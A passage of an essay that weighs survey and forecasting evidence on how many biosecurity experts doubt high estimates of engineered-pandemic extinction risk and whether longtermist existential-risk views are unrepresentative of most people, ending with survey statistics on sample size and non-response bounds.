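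According to that reader, Thorstad cites three sources in part 10: health researchers from King's College London, an expert panel on bioweapons that one of them convened, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. The King's College paper appears to be *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). One of the "myths" it sets out to correct is that terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill very large numbers of people. It objects that policymakers have portrayed bioterrorism as an imminent danger and emphasised mass casualties, although hardly anyone has analysed who the terrorists might be.

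This is a serious criticism of American policy after 2001, but it doesn't include a probability for 2100. A specialist could agree with all of it and still see a 1 percent chance of extinction over a century in which the technology keeps improving. A forum reader made a similar point about criticism of the foundation Open Philanthropy by Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College. The reader accepted that the dangers that worried the foundation were extremely unlikely in the near term. But the foundation was more worried about later decades, and thought that even an unlikely disaster deserved attention if it would do enough harm.

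### Eleven experts out of how many?

One forum reader counted at most eleven experts behind the claim, seven who wrote two papers and four who sat on a panel. Another reader asked how many experts reject the high estimates and how many experts there are. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether nearly everyone in the field agrees with the eleven sceptics or hardly anyone does. The Oregon petition on climate change had the same fault, despite having more than 31,000 signatures. The panel is also weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because organisers often know in advance what panel members think.

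Thorstad could reply that he offered these experts as examples, and that people who have published on a question have probably thought about it harder than people who fill in a questionnaire. Both points are reasonable, and they are good reasons to read the papers. But examples can only support the claim that some specialists think the threat has been exaggerated. They can't establish that most experts do.

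The other complaint concerns the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Thorstad reports in part 11 that the superforecasters lowered their median estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. A forum reader objected that he left out the biology experts, whose median rose from 0.7 to 1 percent. The organisers' own account, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, confirms both final figures and the direction of both changes.

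The superforecasters' figure is evidence about the risk, but not about what biologists believe. The biologists' 1 percent is at the bottom of the range that Thorstad attacks. It is about a third of Ord's estimate, and Ord warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The real disagreement may be even smaller, because Ord's estimate includes catastrophes short of extinction and the tournament question covered only extinction. The reader was right that the difference between 1 and 3.3 percent is hardly deep scepticism, though the superforecasters, whose estimate is more than 300 times lower than Ord's, are deeply sceptical.

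### The tournament's seven biology experts

The same reader also said that "expert consensus" had moved in the opposite direction to Thorstad's argument. This is the same mistake in reverse. The 1 percent figure is the median estimate of the seven biology experts, out of an original 14, who stayed to the end. Eight of the 14 were graduate students and one was a professor.

Williams reports that the experts' median also rose slightly among the seven who answered both times, so the departure of the other seven didn't cause the rise. But the median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so it can move when a single person changes their mind. Even if the Institute had drawn the seven at random from the whole field, their answers would be weak evidence of the field's median. To be 95 percent confident of including it, one would have to take the whole range from the lowest answer to the highest.

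The experts weren't a random sample. The Institute had found some of them through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 42 percent of the tournament's 80 experts on all subjects had been to an effective altruism meetup. When a reader asked about this, the organisers said their biology experts were probably more worried about catastrophic and existential risks than attendees of the Global Health Security Conference would be. They also said they didn't know what a sampling frame for biosecurity experts would look like.

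Participants did not debate this question in the tournament either. The Institute feared that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill everyone might give someone dangerous ideas, so it asked about extinction and catastrophe from pathogens only in the two surveys and did not ask for reasons. The superforecasters may have lowered their estimate because of what they heard about related questions, but nobody had to persuade them on this one. These were the final medians:

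| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| A natural pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Number of biological attacks by 2050 that each kill more than 100,000 people | 0.19 | 0 |

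The biology experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of about four on the probability that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity, but by a factor of 100 on the probability of extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for the smaller catastrophe suggests that, very roughly, the experts expected one in three such catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters one in 80. They therefore disagree mainly about what happens after such a pandemic has begun. Training in biology helps with only part of that question, because the answer also depends on how governments respond and how isolated some communities are.

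The last row of the table is the tournament's best support for Thorstad. His statement in part 11 was about large-scale attacks, and the median biology expert expected none that would kill more than 100,000 people before 2050. Even the superforecasters expected more. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the same experts' 1 percent chance of extinction. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their answers about particular causes. The experts may also have been thinking of causes that the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen by itself. The extinction estimate also covers 50 more years, which must account for some of the difference. Two people could draw opposite conclusions from these seven experts by quoting different answers.

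### A survey of 46 experts about a smaller disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute later recruited a larger group for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute called the project the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might help people use bioweapons.

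The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming language models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also add safeguards and the law requires screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had recommended conditional questions like these, because experts who give a single overall estimate have to guess which policies governments will adopt.

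The median respondent thought that language models wouldn't pass the virology test until after 2030. The team then ran the comparison and found that models had already passed it. The experts' lower estimate therefore assumed slower AI progress than had already occurred.

None of this shows what the experts think about extinction. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one in 80,000 people now alive. If the risk stayed at 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic by 2100 would be roughly 20 percent. For extinction risk to reach 1 percent, about one in 20 of these epidemics would have to kill everyone. For 3.3 percent, it would have to be about one in seven, and for the superforecasters' 0.01 percent, about one in 2,000. The median expert's forecast in the 2025 study is compatible with any of these views.

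The group may not be typical either. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, reports that the Institute asked 1,500 experts to take part, so only about 3 percent finished. The Institute told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Many must have declined because they were busy, not because of their view of the risk. But someone willing to give up two working days probably thinks the subject matters. At least 23 of the 46 experts, or 1.5 percent of those invited, gave a yearly risk of 0.3 percent or more.

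The later study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, compared some forecasts with the result of a randomised trial. Active Site had run the trial in mid-2025 to measure how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. The superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. Their accuracy gives Thorstad some reason to take superforecasters seriously on biology, although predicting a trial of laboratory skills is very different from predicting extinction. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts, which the two sides' estimates had not done in the 2022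 tournament.

### What twelve specialists found most concerning

Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, chose a very different group. They contacted 25 senior specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 agreed to an interview in February 2024. Twelve of them then took part in a two-round Delphi survey. The participants' workplaces included public health institutes, military laboratories, universities and the gene synthesis industry, and most participants had a doctorate and a publication record. Some attend meetings of the working group of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

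Sabra and colleagues asked these specialists which of several threats most concerned them, and converted the answers into points. Natural outbreaks ranked first with 54 points, followed by the accidental release of a natural pathogen with 42. The deliberate release of a natural pathogen and the accidental release of a modified one each got 39. The deliberate release of a modified pathogen ranked last with 31.

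A sceptic could fairly cite this ranking as a sign that senior specialists have other priorities, but it doesn't show whether they accept Ord's figure, because it contains no probabilities. An expert could rank deliberate release last because the other threats are more likely to cause deaths in the next few years, and still think it the most likely to end civilisation. The AI researchers in the University College London survey may have made a similar distinction when so few of them named extinction as their greatest worry.

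The same panel expressed more concern in other answers. Eleven of the 12 thought that synthetic biological weapons might become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years, and eight of those eleven thought it could happen within 10. The panel agreed that regulation would not keep pace with the technology and that experts themselves are not sufficiently aware of these weapons. If the panel is right about experts, a poll of the wider field would collect many low estimates from people who have never considered the danger, which would be poor evidence that the danger is small.

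The panel's size and make-up limit what anyone can infer from it. Sabra and colleagues recruited some participants through referrals, and they acknowledge that people tend to recommend colleagues similar to themselves. Five of the 12 participants didn't claim even moderate knowledge of synthetic weapons. All 12 worked in German-speaking countries, so their views may differ from those of specialists in the United States or China.

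### Does anyone know what most experts think?

The 2026 forum post concludes from the tournament, the 2025 study and Sabra's panel that the data aren't good enough to show what experts think, but it gets several details wrong. It describes the tournament's biology experts as 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, whereas Williams counts 14 experts, only one of whom specialised in that field. It gives their final estimate of an engineered catastrophe as 0.8 percent, which was the superforecasters' estimate. The experts' was 3 percent. It also says that Sabra's panel was only slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than about engineered ones, which is hard to reconcile with 54 points for natural outbreaks and 31 for the deliberate release of a modified pathogen. The 0.8 percent figure makes experts look less worried than they were, while the claim about Sabra's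 panel makes them look more worried.

The conclusion still holds after these corrections. Of the studies the post discusses, only the tournament asked biology experts for the probability of extinction, and only seven of them answered at the end. The post treats Sabra's study as better evidence because it had a better response rate and didn't select people for their interest in existential risk. Those are fair reasons to trust it more as a measure of general concern. But the 2025 study is more informative about how likely a man-made epidemic is, because its 46 experts gave probabilities.

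The post's author searched with Google, Google Scholar and ChatGPT, and may have missed relevant work. The post doesn't discuss an earlier Delphi study of the threat from biological weapons, which Sabra and colleagues mention, or *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024) by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts anonymously and found that they disagreed on many of the field's most important questions. These interviews can't show which view is more common, but they give some reason to doubt that the field has a settled opinion in either direction.

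In the comments, someone who appears to be the author goes further than the post. They write that virtually nobody who worries about engineered pandemics is worried about existential risk, and put their own estimate at around one in ten million. The claim about other people has no more support than Thorstad's. The median estimate of extinction risk among the tournament's seven biology experts was 1 percent, so at least four of them put it at 1 percent or higher. Those experts may be very unusual, but the commenter can't know that without the large survey the post asks for.

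The author wants that survey because the foundation Coefficient Giving has spent more than $290 million on biosecurity, with a special interest in engineered pandemics. If few experts share this concern, the author argues, the money may be going to the wrong place. That is possible, but grants for better disease surveillance, for instance, would also help against natural outbreaks, which Sabra's panel found most concerning. Another commenter thought a single measure of fear would be too crude. A survey could ask virologists about specific steps within their expertise, since they may know little about how AI could change the risk.

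Some published specialists think the threat of bioterrorism has been exaggerated, and superforecasters put the chance of extinction far below Ord's estimate. No survey shows that most biosecurity experts agree with Ord. But this evidence doesn't support Thorstad's claim that most of them are deeply sceptical. A few people with relevant training gave estimates close to Ord's, though these don't amount to a consensus, and the rise from 0.7 to 1 percent doesn't show that expert opinion has moved. Readers can't yet take Thorstad's advice to follow the experts' example, because nobody knows what most of those experts believe.

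## Is the leading approach to existential risk unrepresentative of what people believe?

Cremer and Kemp make a claim similar to Thorstad's, but about people in general rather than experts in one profession. They write that the techno-utopian approach "is not representative of what most humans alive now believe".

Critics of the leading approach to existential risk argue that it dominates research, that its values affect what researchers count as a risk and what they recommend, and that few people share those values. Since nobody knows which moral view is right, they think it is dangerous for a field that wants to influence everyone's future to rely on this one alone. They say that the number of people who share the approach's values doesn't show whether its philosophical foundations are right or wrong.

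Bostrom's definition of existential risk shows how values can enter the research. It includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would one that died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat these outcomes as morally equivalent. Putting two things in one category doesn't make them equally bad, since shoplifting and murder are both crimes. But the category determines what the field tries to prevent, so someone who would welcome the billion-year society has good reason to object.

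Ord tries to leave the question of values open by speaking only of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then take their time deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to that potential without some idea of what it is. They see no reason why people who value virtue, freedom or equality must abhor a future without industry. A reader of their post on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that nearly half of all children would die in such a world, which is a reason to avoid it on almost any moral view. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is a simpler case, because most people would presumably want to prevent it.

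They also expect a more diverse field to be more accurate, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found in theory and in simulations that varied groups of problem solvers can outperform groups of individually better ones. This finding supports including varied ways of thinking, but it doesn't support matching the public's moral values. A field could recruit historians, engineers and economists who were all total utilitarians and still gain much of this benefit.

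### Does the approach dominate the field?

Cremer and Kemp's numerical evidence for the approach's dominance is a count of citations. In May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations of two papers by Bostrom, from 2002 and 2013, and 24 of a 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas, one of the few to propose a different framework. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and much of the gap comes from the papers' ages. Bostrom's had been available for about 19 and 8 years, and the 2018 paper for about three. Bostrom's work averaged roughly 39 citations per paper per year, compared with 8 for the 2018 paper, which reduces the ratio from 44 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

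Citing a paper doesn't mean endorsing it. Cremer and Kemp cite both of Bostrom's papers to criticise them. Even Bostrom doesn't always assert the values in question. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which Cremer and Kemp consider one of the clearest statements of the approach, he says that reducing existential risk should be the top priority "for standard utilitarians". He is working out what follows from a moral theory, and a reader can accept his reasoning without accepting the theory.

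The critics have better evidence in the field's best-known books. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* share much of the same vision, as does Karnofsky, who helped to run one of the field's largest funders. This is good evidence that the approach is the most influential one in public, but it doesn't show how much of the field's research depends on it. Researchers could find out by taking a random sample of papers and recording which ones reach conclusions that depend on total utilitarianism.

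Such a team would first have to decide what counts as techno-utopian. Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", so a text can belong to it without supporting every element, much as countries can be capitalist in different ways. This is a sensible way to describe a tradition, but it means that a virologist who borrows Bostrom's definition adds to the approach's dominance even if she rejects total utilitarianism. Members of the public, by contrast, apparently have to accept all three doctrines before they count as sharing the approach. Applying a loose rule to texts and a strict one to people would make almost any school of thought look dominant in the literature and rare among the public.

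### What do the surveys of philosophers show?

Cremer and Kemp first support their claim that few people share these values by citing Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey of 931 philosophers. In that survey, 23.6 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Cremer and Kemp correctly infer that total utilitarians were fewer still, since total utilitarianism is one form of utilitarianism, which is itself one form of consequentialism.

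However, no rival theory was much more popular. About 26 percent favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and about 18 percent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The rest gave some other answer. A field built entirely on deontology would have been almost as unrepresentative of these philosophers as one built on consequentialism. The result supports Cremer and Kemp's advice to use several moral views, but it doesn't show that the techno-utopian approach is unusually unrepresentative. It also isn't direct evidence of what the public believes, since the respondents were university philosophers.

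*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, gives more recent figures from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. About 31 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 percent towards deontology and 37 percent towards virtue ethics. Consequentialism hasn't necessarily become more popular, because the new survey made it easier to accept more than one option, as Chalmers explained in a comment under *2020 PhilPapers Survey Begins* on Daily Nous, a website for philosophers. *What Philosophers Believe*, on the same site, cautions against comparing the two years directly because the survey population changed.

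*PhilPapers Survey 2020* lists the question's options as "deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics". These options don't separate total utilitarianism from other forms of consequentialism, so the number of philosophers who hold the view that Cremer and Kemp object to is unknown.

### Members of a club and the rest of the world

Their evidence on transhumanism is weaker. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of them men, with a median age of 30 to 33. The survey covers only people who joined an association, not everyone who agrees with its ideas. Most people who worry about the environment have never joined an environmental group, and members probably differ from the rest in age, income and education. To find out how common transhumanist beliefs are, someone would have to ask the general public whether it would be good to extend human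 life indefinitely or to enhance the human mind.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept some or all of the premises of transhumanism if asked. Yet a few paragraphs later they call it one of "three rather uncommon positions" and conclude that the combination of all three is "likely" rare among the world's population. At the start of the same section, they state without qualification that most people don't share the leading approach.

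The approach may still be unrepresentative. A combination of beliefs can't be more common than the rarest of them, so good evidence that few people accept strong longtermism, for example, would be enough to show this. Most people have probably never considered the view that effects millions of years from now should decide a choice today, but they may accept it when someone explains it. Cremer and Kemp also think that what people would prefer after deliberation matters. The two studies they cite on ordinary people's moral intuitions are therefore more relevant than either of the surveys above. Cremer and Kemp fairly report that both studies partly support the approach, and that this support depends on context and wording.

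### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The first of these studies, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

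People who care mainly about the victims should judge the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead to be greater than the difference between 80 percent dead and extinction, because it involves four times as many deaths. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because survivors could rebuild civilisation while extinction would mean no future generations. Schubert and colleagues say that people who agree with him find extinction "uniquely bad". This belief is close to the core of the techno-utopian approach, though people can hold it without being total utilitarians.

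The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

| Version of the question | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – |
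| Humans become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants live in a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, only about a fifth of the British and American participants agreed with Parfit, while people who work to reduce existential risk consistently agreed with him in a further study with 71 participants. These results are some of the best evidence for Cremer and Kemp's charge. Testing the charge requires comparing the field's answers with the public's, and that small further study comes closer to doing so than the others.

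The other versions make the result less clear. When the researchers merely reminded people that humanity could have a long future, the share who agreed with Parfit roughly doubled. In the version with a very good future, most people agreed with him. A longtermist could fairly conclude that much of the disagreement is about what the future will be like, not about values. In a separate American sample of 183, people on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future found extinction worse.

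A critic could reply that the most favourable version leaves out everything uncertain about the future. Participants read that there would be no more wars, crime or depression and that the future would be better "in every conceivable way". They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the loss of billions of additional happy lives. Their answers don't show that they would accept strong longtermism when the future is uncertain and protecting it requires sacrifices today.

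### A priority, but not the top one

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) used several American samples and one Chinese sample, all recruited online. In surveys of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 Chinese participants, between 66 and 70 percent said that human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than 10 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

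In the smaller American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on this and believed it was spending 2 percent. If these answers reflect what people want, giving the public more control over the field's agenda might greatly increase spending on preventing extinction.

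But when the other American group had to rank eight goals, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind better healthcare, less poverty, better education, less homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above only better transport and fewer car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it should be society's top priority. The median answer was 30 percent among Americans and 40 percent among Chinese participants, while their median estimates of the actual risk were 5 and 15 percent. Among the 185 Americans, 71 percent gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, yet 63 percent had agreed that extinction should already be the top priority, so at least a third must have given both answers. As with the AI researchers, quoting only one of these questions could make the same people look either very worried or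 fairly relaxed.

These thresholds are hard to reconcile with strong longtermism as Bostrom applies it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that 10^54 people will live in the future. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. On this reasoning, preventing extinction could deserve priority even if the risk were tiny, but the median American wanted the risk to reach 30 percent before giving it priority.

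People don't seem to disagree merely because they don't know how to use expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, a 10- to 15-minute lesson on the method didn't lead people to give extinction a higher priority. One short lesson is a weak test of what people would believe after long reflection, and samples recruited online may not match either country's population. Still, the finding supports Cremer and Kemp on strong longtermism better than anything they cite.

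### Is it good to create happy people?

Total utilitarians think an additional happy life makes the world better, even if nobody else benefits. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would not give future lives the same moral weight as existing ones. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues report nine experiments on related beliefs, with 5,776 participants.

Caviola and colleagues found that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Other things being equal, they preferred populations with more total well-being, as total utilitarians do, but also those with higher average well-being. Some even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. The preference for total well-being grew stronger when the researchers encouraged them to reflect.

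These answers suggest that accepting one part of total utilitarianism is fairly common, though few people apply the whole theory. It is unclear how much the participants cared about the new people themselves. A reader of the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* pointed out that someone may call a new life good because it makes the parents happy. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint.

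Participants also seem to have given suffering much more weight than a simple sum of happiness and suffering would when they considered creating a whole new world. In a pilot study with 172 people, the median participant would create one only if it contained at least 1,000 happy people for every 10 who suffered. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, suggests that people might be similarly cautious about populating other planets, but acknowledges that researchers would need to ask about that directly. If the group is right, many people who welcome a new happy child would still reject the techno-utopian hope of filling space with as many happy beings as possible.

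### Concern for future generations is not strong longtermism

*Responsibility to future generations*, an article on climate attitudes, combines four surveys from 34 countries. It concludes that people are concerned for future generations even when helping them means fewer benefits for people alive today. This concern was almost unrelated to age, gender or political ideology.

The wording of such surveys strongly affects their results. In European surveys from 1988 and 2008, with 41,899 participants in 31 countries, the share expressing responsibility to future generations ranged from 25 to 79 percent. In one study, interviewers recorded whether people mentioned future generations on their own. In another, participants chose from a list of reasons to act on climate change. Ticking "future generations" on a list is much easier than thinking of them unprompted, and people who tick it may mainly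 be expressing support for climate policy.

A more recent survey in Germany, Italy and Czechia has a similar limitation. *Perceptions of assisted reproductive technologies in wildlife conservation* (2026) found that respondents were more concerned about the effects of environmental problems on future generations than on "all people". They worried slightly more about their own health and future.

People also tend to put less weight on the needs of later generations when dividing resources with them, according to a survey described in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*. Participants read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years, which probably made the future feel closer than usual. Yet even 250 years is very short compared with the millions of years that longtermists have in mind.

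A grandmother may accept higher energy bills to leave her grandchildren a better climate without believing that people a million years from now matter as much as her neighbours, or that their numbers should outweigh the needs of everyone alive. Supporters of existential risk research can therefore use these surveys to show that protecting the future is a popular aim, but not that strong longtermism is popular. Critics can't treat the rarity of strong longtermism as evidence that people don't want the future protected. A direct test would ask people to choose between saving a million lives now and slightly improving humanity's chance of surviving for millions of years, and then ask again after they had discussed the choice.

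### Did each side apply the same standard of evidence?

When Cremer and Kemp published their paper in 2021, Cremer wrote in the accompanying forum post that reviewers had demanded far more proof from them than from authors with more orthodox views. The paper had more than 20 reviewers, and Cremer and Kemp had approached about half of them because they expected scepticism. Cremer complained that the field had adopted other ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. Her main example was differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order.

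A reader called Rubi replied that the paper often asserted that a case existed, "along with one or two citations", instead of making the case. Readers couldn't tell whether the citations reflected a consensus. Rubi was especially annoyed by the statement that it is "unclear" why differential development would work better than bans, and thought one of the reviewers must have offered a reason.

Cremer replied that there were of course arguments for it, some on the forum, but that peer-reviewed evidence was lacking. She called it an incredibly high bar to expect the authors to answer every hypothetical counterargument, and said that nobody applied it to the field's key texts. She wrote that the paper should be read like a research agenda. Rubi responded that they had asked for answers only to the most obvious counterarguments.

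Cremer has the stronger argument on differential development. Anyone who wants governments to adopt a policy should be able to show why it would work, and a forum debate is weak evidence for that. Rubi also overlooked Cremer and Kemp's discussion of a common objection to bans, that military and economic competition will push countries to build any technology that gives them an advantage. They reply that a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research in that field. One treaty doesn't show that countries could agree to stop developing AI, so their alternative needs more evidence too.

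The complaint about one or two citations is much fairer when applied to the claim about representativeness, although Rubi didn't single out that part of the paper. Cremer and Kemp cite one survey of philosophers, one of transhumanists and two studies of ordinary people for a claim about most of humanity, and both studies of ordinary people give the approach some support. Calling the paper a research agenda doesn't excuse this, because in the abstract they present the approach's reliance on a "non-representative moral worldview" as a finding, not an open question.

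They also held Ord's evidence to a stricter standard than their own. They doubted the machine learning survey he used, which at least asked AI researchers about AI, while their own survey of transhumanists didn't include the public whose views they were describing. Their doubts about Ord's survey may be justified, but someone who raises them can't then use a survey of one association's members to support a claim about the world.

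It is harder to judge whether the reviewers were biased. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. That may be true, but she gave no figures, the reviews were private, and the group was small, at about 20 people. Reviewers who know a field well may also object more because they notice more mistakes. The field could test for bias by sending reviewers two versions of a paper with equally good evidence, one supporting the orthodox view and one criticising it.

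Cremer and Kemp had a chance to strengthen their case when Open Book Publishers reprinted their paper in 2024. The reprint uses the same 23.6 percent from 2009, 760 transhumanists from 2007 and citation counts from May 2021, although the results of the newer survey of philosophers had since come out. They revised their definition of "existential ethics", their name for the study of which forms of society are good, to explicitly cover how societies should be organised today. They also added a list of highlights, which describes the techno-utopian approach as currently dominant and "not representative of the values of most human beings", omitting the "likely" that qualifies this second claim in the body of the text.

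## How much evidence does it take to call a view unrepresentative?

Thorstad's "most experts" and Cremer and Kemp's "most human beings" are claims about proportions, so survey statistics can show how much evidence they need. Both need far more evidence than the claim that some experts doubt a danger, which anyone can establish by naming a few who have said so. Calling a view fringe usually takes even more evidence, because it means that only a small share of people hold the view.

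| Claim | Evidence it needs | Smallest random sample that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Some experts doubt this | Named experts who have said so | None |
| Most experts doubt this | A defined population, a sampling method, and an estimate whose margin of error excludes half | 5 people, if they all doubt it |
| This is a fringe view (under 5% hold it) | The same, but with an upper limit on support below 5% | 59 people, if none of them holds it |
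| This view is unrepresentative | An upper limit on its share of a stated population, and a measure of its influence that is well above that limit | Depends on the size of the gap |

The sample sizes are for 95 percent confidence. The last row needs two measurements because a view can be rare without being unrepresentative. A view held by a fifth of a field's researchers has about the influence one would expect if it shapes a quarter of the field's work, but it is fair to call the view unrepresentative if it shapes four-fifths.

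This grading applies ordinary survey logic, but no profession has agreed on it, and the 5 percent limit for a fringe view is arbitrary. Professional standards for surveys mainly cover disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, for instance, asks pollsters to state which population they studied, how they drew the sample, what they asked and how many people answered. It doesn't say how much evidence pollsters need before they can write "most". Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to also publish a margin of error that covers non-response as well as random sampling error.

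Bourget and Chalmers point out in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that philosophers use claims about which views are common in their field to justify their choice of which views to take seriously, so these claims should be well grounded.

### What eleven experts can show

A forum reader counted at most eleven experts behind Thorstad's claim about biosecurity. Suppose the eleven were a random sample of the field and all doubted the high estimates. If a share d of the field has such doubts, the chance that all eleven do is d^11, which is 5 percent when d is about 0.76. We could therefore be 95 percent confident that at least 76 percent of the field has doubts.

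Eleven people would therefore be enough to support "most", but not to call the high estimates a fringe view, because up to 24 percent of the field might still accept them.

If someone picked the eleven because they were sceptics, the calculation doesn't apply and there is no useful lower limit.

Random samples are rarely unanimous, and a divided one has to be larger. Out of 100 randomly chosen experts, at least 59 would have to doubt a claim before we could be 95 percent confident that most of the field does. For a sample of n people, the usual margin of error on a share p is

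1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is largest when p is one half. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires about 385 people. A small field needs fewer, because the sample covers more of it. In a field of 1,000 experts, about 278 would do.

All these figures assume that everyone in the sample answers. In the surveys at issue here, most people didn't.

### The worst case for non-response

The economist Charles Manski worked out in 1989 what a survey can show if we know nothing at all about the people who didn't reply. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who hold a view, and q the unknown share among everyone else. The share in the whole population is then

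r × p + (1 − r) × q.

The survey measures the response rate, r, and the share of respondents who hold the view, p. It doesn't measure the share of nonrespondents who hold it, q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The share of the whole group who hold the view could therefore be as low as rp, if q is 0, or as high as rp + 1 − r, if q is 1. The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

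| Survey and view | Response rate | Share of respondents | Worst-case range for everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009: consequentialism | 47% | 23.6% | 11% to 64% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 15% | 38% | 6% to 91% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: existential risk is the greatest worry | 4% | 3.4% | 0.1% to 96% |

At a response rate of 4 percent, the range excludes almost nothing. Even the survey of philosophers, which Cremer and Kemp cite as evidence that consequentialism is a minority view, doesn't exclude a consequentialist majority. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, were nevertheless pleased with their response rate (931 of the 1,974 people in the target group) and thought it high enough for reasonable inferences about the whole group, though they accepted that there might be some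 selection bias.

The lower end of the range can't be higher than the response rate, so if fewer than half of those invited reply, the worst case can't support a conclusion about "most" people, even if every respondent agrees. To show that fewer than 5 percent hold a view, even in the worst case, a survey would need a response rate above 95 percent. The AI Impacts survey still supports the claim that some AI researchers are worried, because the 6 percent at the bottom of its range represents about a thousand people who gave that answer.

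Dominitz and Manski apply the same reasoning to an election poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College in the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski calculate that someone who knew nothing about the preferences of voters who did not respond should report 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

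Their 50.1 percent is the midpoint of the worst-case range, which minimises the largest possible error. The same rule applied to the AI Impacts survey gives 48 percent instead of 38, so a critic who insists that we know nothing about the AI researchers who didn't reply would have to raise the estimate of how many are worried.

### Which assumptions narrow the range?

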